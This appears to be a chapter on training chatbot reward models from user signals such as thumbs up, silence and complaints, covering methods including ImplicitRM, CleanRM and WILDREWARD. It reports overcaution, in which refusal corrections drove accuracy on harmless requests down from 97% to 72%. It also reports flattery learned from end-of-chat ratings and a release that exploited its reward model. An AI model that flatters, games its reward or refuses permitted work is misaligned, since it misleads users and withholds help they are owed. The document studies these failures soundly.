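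Nie and colleagues later described where such a bias can come from. They work on the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they trained classifiers to predict five user signals, including thumbs up and whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that make these classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards:

- Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The classifier learns to reward flattery, which the researchers connect with the problem in ChatGPT.
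- Users rarely reward a clarifying question. If someone asks for a travel plan and the chatbot first asks about the budget, the thumbs up goes to the finished plan, even if the question is what made it good. The classifier then favours long answers over questions.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images. The classifier can therefore predict ratings from the task without judging the answer.
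- The classifier pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

All four problems come from attributing a rating to one answer when something else caused it. More ratings of the same kind would not fix them, just as more accepted code would not fix Copilot's bias toward short suggestions.

The team's twelfth release failed. It beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons judged by a reward model on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a trial with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely changed. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model, so they now try to keep such win rates below 65%.

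The team kept two of the five signals, thumbs up and continuing the conversation, but only as additional scores for selecting training examples. For each prompt, a chatbot writes several answers, reward models rank them, and the team trains the next version on the best one if its score is high enough. The main score comes from annotators' comparisons. Wan and colleagues noted about robots that a judge's errors do less harm when it only selects examples. But Meta AI also used its heart classifier to select the best of four answers, over thousands of training steps, and the chatbot still produced goodbyes. The smaller role of thumbs probably limits the harm as much as the use of selection does.

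### What silence means

Dislikes are even rarer than hearts. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese chatbot and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. They also looked for other signs of dissatisfaction, using simple rules and a language model to check the matches:

| Sign | Number found |
|---|---|
| User repeats the question | 10,337 |
| User rephrases the question | 4,773 |
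| User moves on too quickly to have read the answer | 756 |
| User complains | 199 |
| User dismisses the answer | 187 |
| User presses dislike | 65 |

People wrote complaints three times as often as they pressed dislike. Counting every answer without a dislike as good would mislabel most of the answers they complained about.

Treating every answer without a thumbs up as bad is just as misleading. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers to tax questions are good, and one in 1,000 satisfied users presses thumbs up. Suppose also that 60% of its comforting messages are good, and five in 1,000 satisfied users press thumbs up. Tax answers then get a thumbs up 0.09% of the time, and comforting messages 0.3%. A perfectly calibrated classifier trained on these labels would score comforting messages more than three times as high as tax answers, even though a smaller share of them are good.

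Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate the two causes. They describe an observed reaction, such as copying an answer, as a product:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is in a position to react. This gives four groups. A reaction can come only from someone who likes the answer and is ready to react. Silence can come from any of the other three. The method, ImplicitRM, trains one classifier for Y* and another for T. If their current estimates for an answer are ŷ and t̂, the chance that the user liked it despite saying nothing is

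$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{\hat{y}\,(1-\hat{t}\,)}{1-\hat{y}\,\hat{t}}$$

If ŷ is 60% and only 10% of satisfied users react to this kind of answer, silence lowers the chance that the user liked it to 57%. If 90% react, silence lowers it to 13%. ImplicitRM uses this lower probability as the label for the silent case, retrains both classifiers, and repeats. Silence therefore counts much more against an answer that people would normally copy than against one they wouldn't.

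Wang and colleagues tested this on three public collections of rated answers. They hid most of the ratings to simulate users not giving feedback, then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. Counting missing ratings as dislikes gave 12%, 15% and 55% on the three collections. ImplicitRM gave 31%, 52% and 79%, compared with 28%, 48% and 75% for the best other method on each collection. A chatbot trained with ImplicitRM's scores also did better on tests of resisting harmful requests.

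The difficult step is estimating ŷ and t̂ separately. If 6% of some kind of answer get a reaction, that fits equally well with 60% being good and 10% of satisfied users reacting, or with 10% being good and 60% reacting. The researchers' proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated chances of belonging to each group are already correct. Their simulations also had far more reactions than real services get, with 10% of good answers getting one even in the sparsest setting. Asking a random sample of users for a rating, as Hotmail did with email, would give more direct evidence of how many silent users are satisfied.

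### Errors that depend on the answer

People who rate answers are more likely to be wrong about some answers than others. A user may give a thumbs down to a chatbot that rightly refuses to help with something dangerous, but seldom to one that gives the correct capital of France. This is instance-dependent noise, in which the error rate depends on the item as well as on its true class. A correction based on average error rates leaves a bias, as it does with users who tire of permission prompts. If people reject 60% of good refusals while both error rates average 10% across all answers, good refusals get an average corrected label of 0.375 instead of 1, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still labels them as bad.

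Ratings alone generally don't reveal the error rates for each kind of answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, therefore use a small set of reliable labels, which a company could get from experts. The method has three steps:

1. A network reads each answer and estimates a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for it. These turn the user's rating into a corrected label, by the formula that Agarwal and Manwani used with one pair of rates for every item.
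2. The method compares the corrected labels with the reliable ones using optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two sets of points. Matching two answers is cheap if their texts are similar and their labels agree. The network adjusts its error rates to reduce the total cost. If experts approve refusals that users have rejected, it can do so by raising the false-alarm rate for refusals.
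3. The reward model trains on the original ratings with the corrected loss, using each answer's own error rates.

The researchers used the same three collections as Wang and colleagues, kept 5% of the training labels as reliable, and flipped some of the rest. This table shows how well each model's scores explained the true labels. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

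| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain over using a single error rate came from the collection most damaged by noise. However, the probability of each label flip depended on another reward model's score, so the flips followed a pattern. Real users' mistakes may be harder to predict from the text.

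*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that needs no reliable labels. It matches the ratings with the reward model's own predictions but leaves a fixed share of them unmatched. If about 20% of ratings seem to be wrong, the method matches the 80% that are easiest to match and ignores the rest. A thumbs down on an answer that closely resembles many liked ones is hard to match, so the reward model doesn't learn from it. In the CleanRM tests, this method did nearly as well as the best rival, at 0.29, 0.46 and 0.77.

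This works if mistaken ratings are exceptions among the ratings of similar answers. If most users reject proper refusals, the few approvals look like mistakes, and the method would tend to discard these correct ratings. The researchers acknowledge that errors which form a consistent pattern could defeat it. Rating errors involving goodbyes and flattery are of this kind. Methods that judge reviewers by how often they agree have the same weakness.

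### How much user feedback is worth

Correcting the ratings is worthwhile only if they contain enough information about quality, and Liu and colleagues found reasons to doubt that they do. In one of their two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to do something harmful, and users praised it when it complied. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

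They also had a stronger model rewrite the answers that had drawn complaints, either using the user's complaint or from the original question alone. A reward model given the complaint scored the complaint-based rewrite higher only 48% of the time. Small chatbots trained on the complaint-based rewrites usually did better on short questions than those trained on the other rewrites, but worse on harder questions. On the hard questions, training on the stronger model's answers to random prompts worked better than training on its answers to the prompts that had led to complaints.

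Hong and colleagues had more success with a classifier trained on about 17,000 explicitly rated answers, half of them dislikes. At one dislike per 615 sessions, collecting that many dislikes would take about 5 million sessions. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the classifier agreed with users' feedback 77.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the best general model without such training. It missed fewer bad answers (28% against 39%) but wrongly flagged more good ones (18% against 11%). Ratings are therefore partly predictable, but these figures measure agreement with users, including any preference they have for flattery.

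*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for user feedback. The researchers analysed follow-up messages from one of the collections Liu and colleagues had used. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They had a language model sort a larger set into five levels of satisfaction and left out the cases that remained unclear, so silence counted as neither approval nor rejection. They then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining 186,000 examples. It did better than several models with up to 70 billion parameters on tests where a polished style can hide a wrong answer, scoring 69.7% on the hardest set. It did worse than the best of them on some other tests, including one where it scored 86.0% against 95.1%. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced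 a better model.

The researchers used a language model to find complaints about proper refusals and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the final dataset. With these corrections, a smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. The corrections also made the model too cautious, as its accuracy on harmless requests, where answering is right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.
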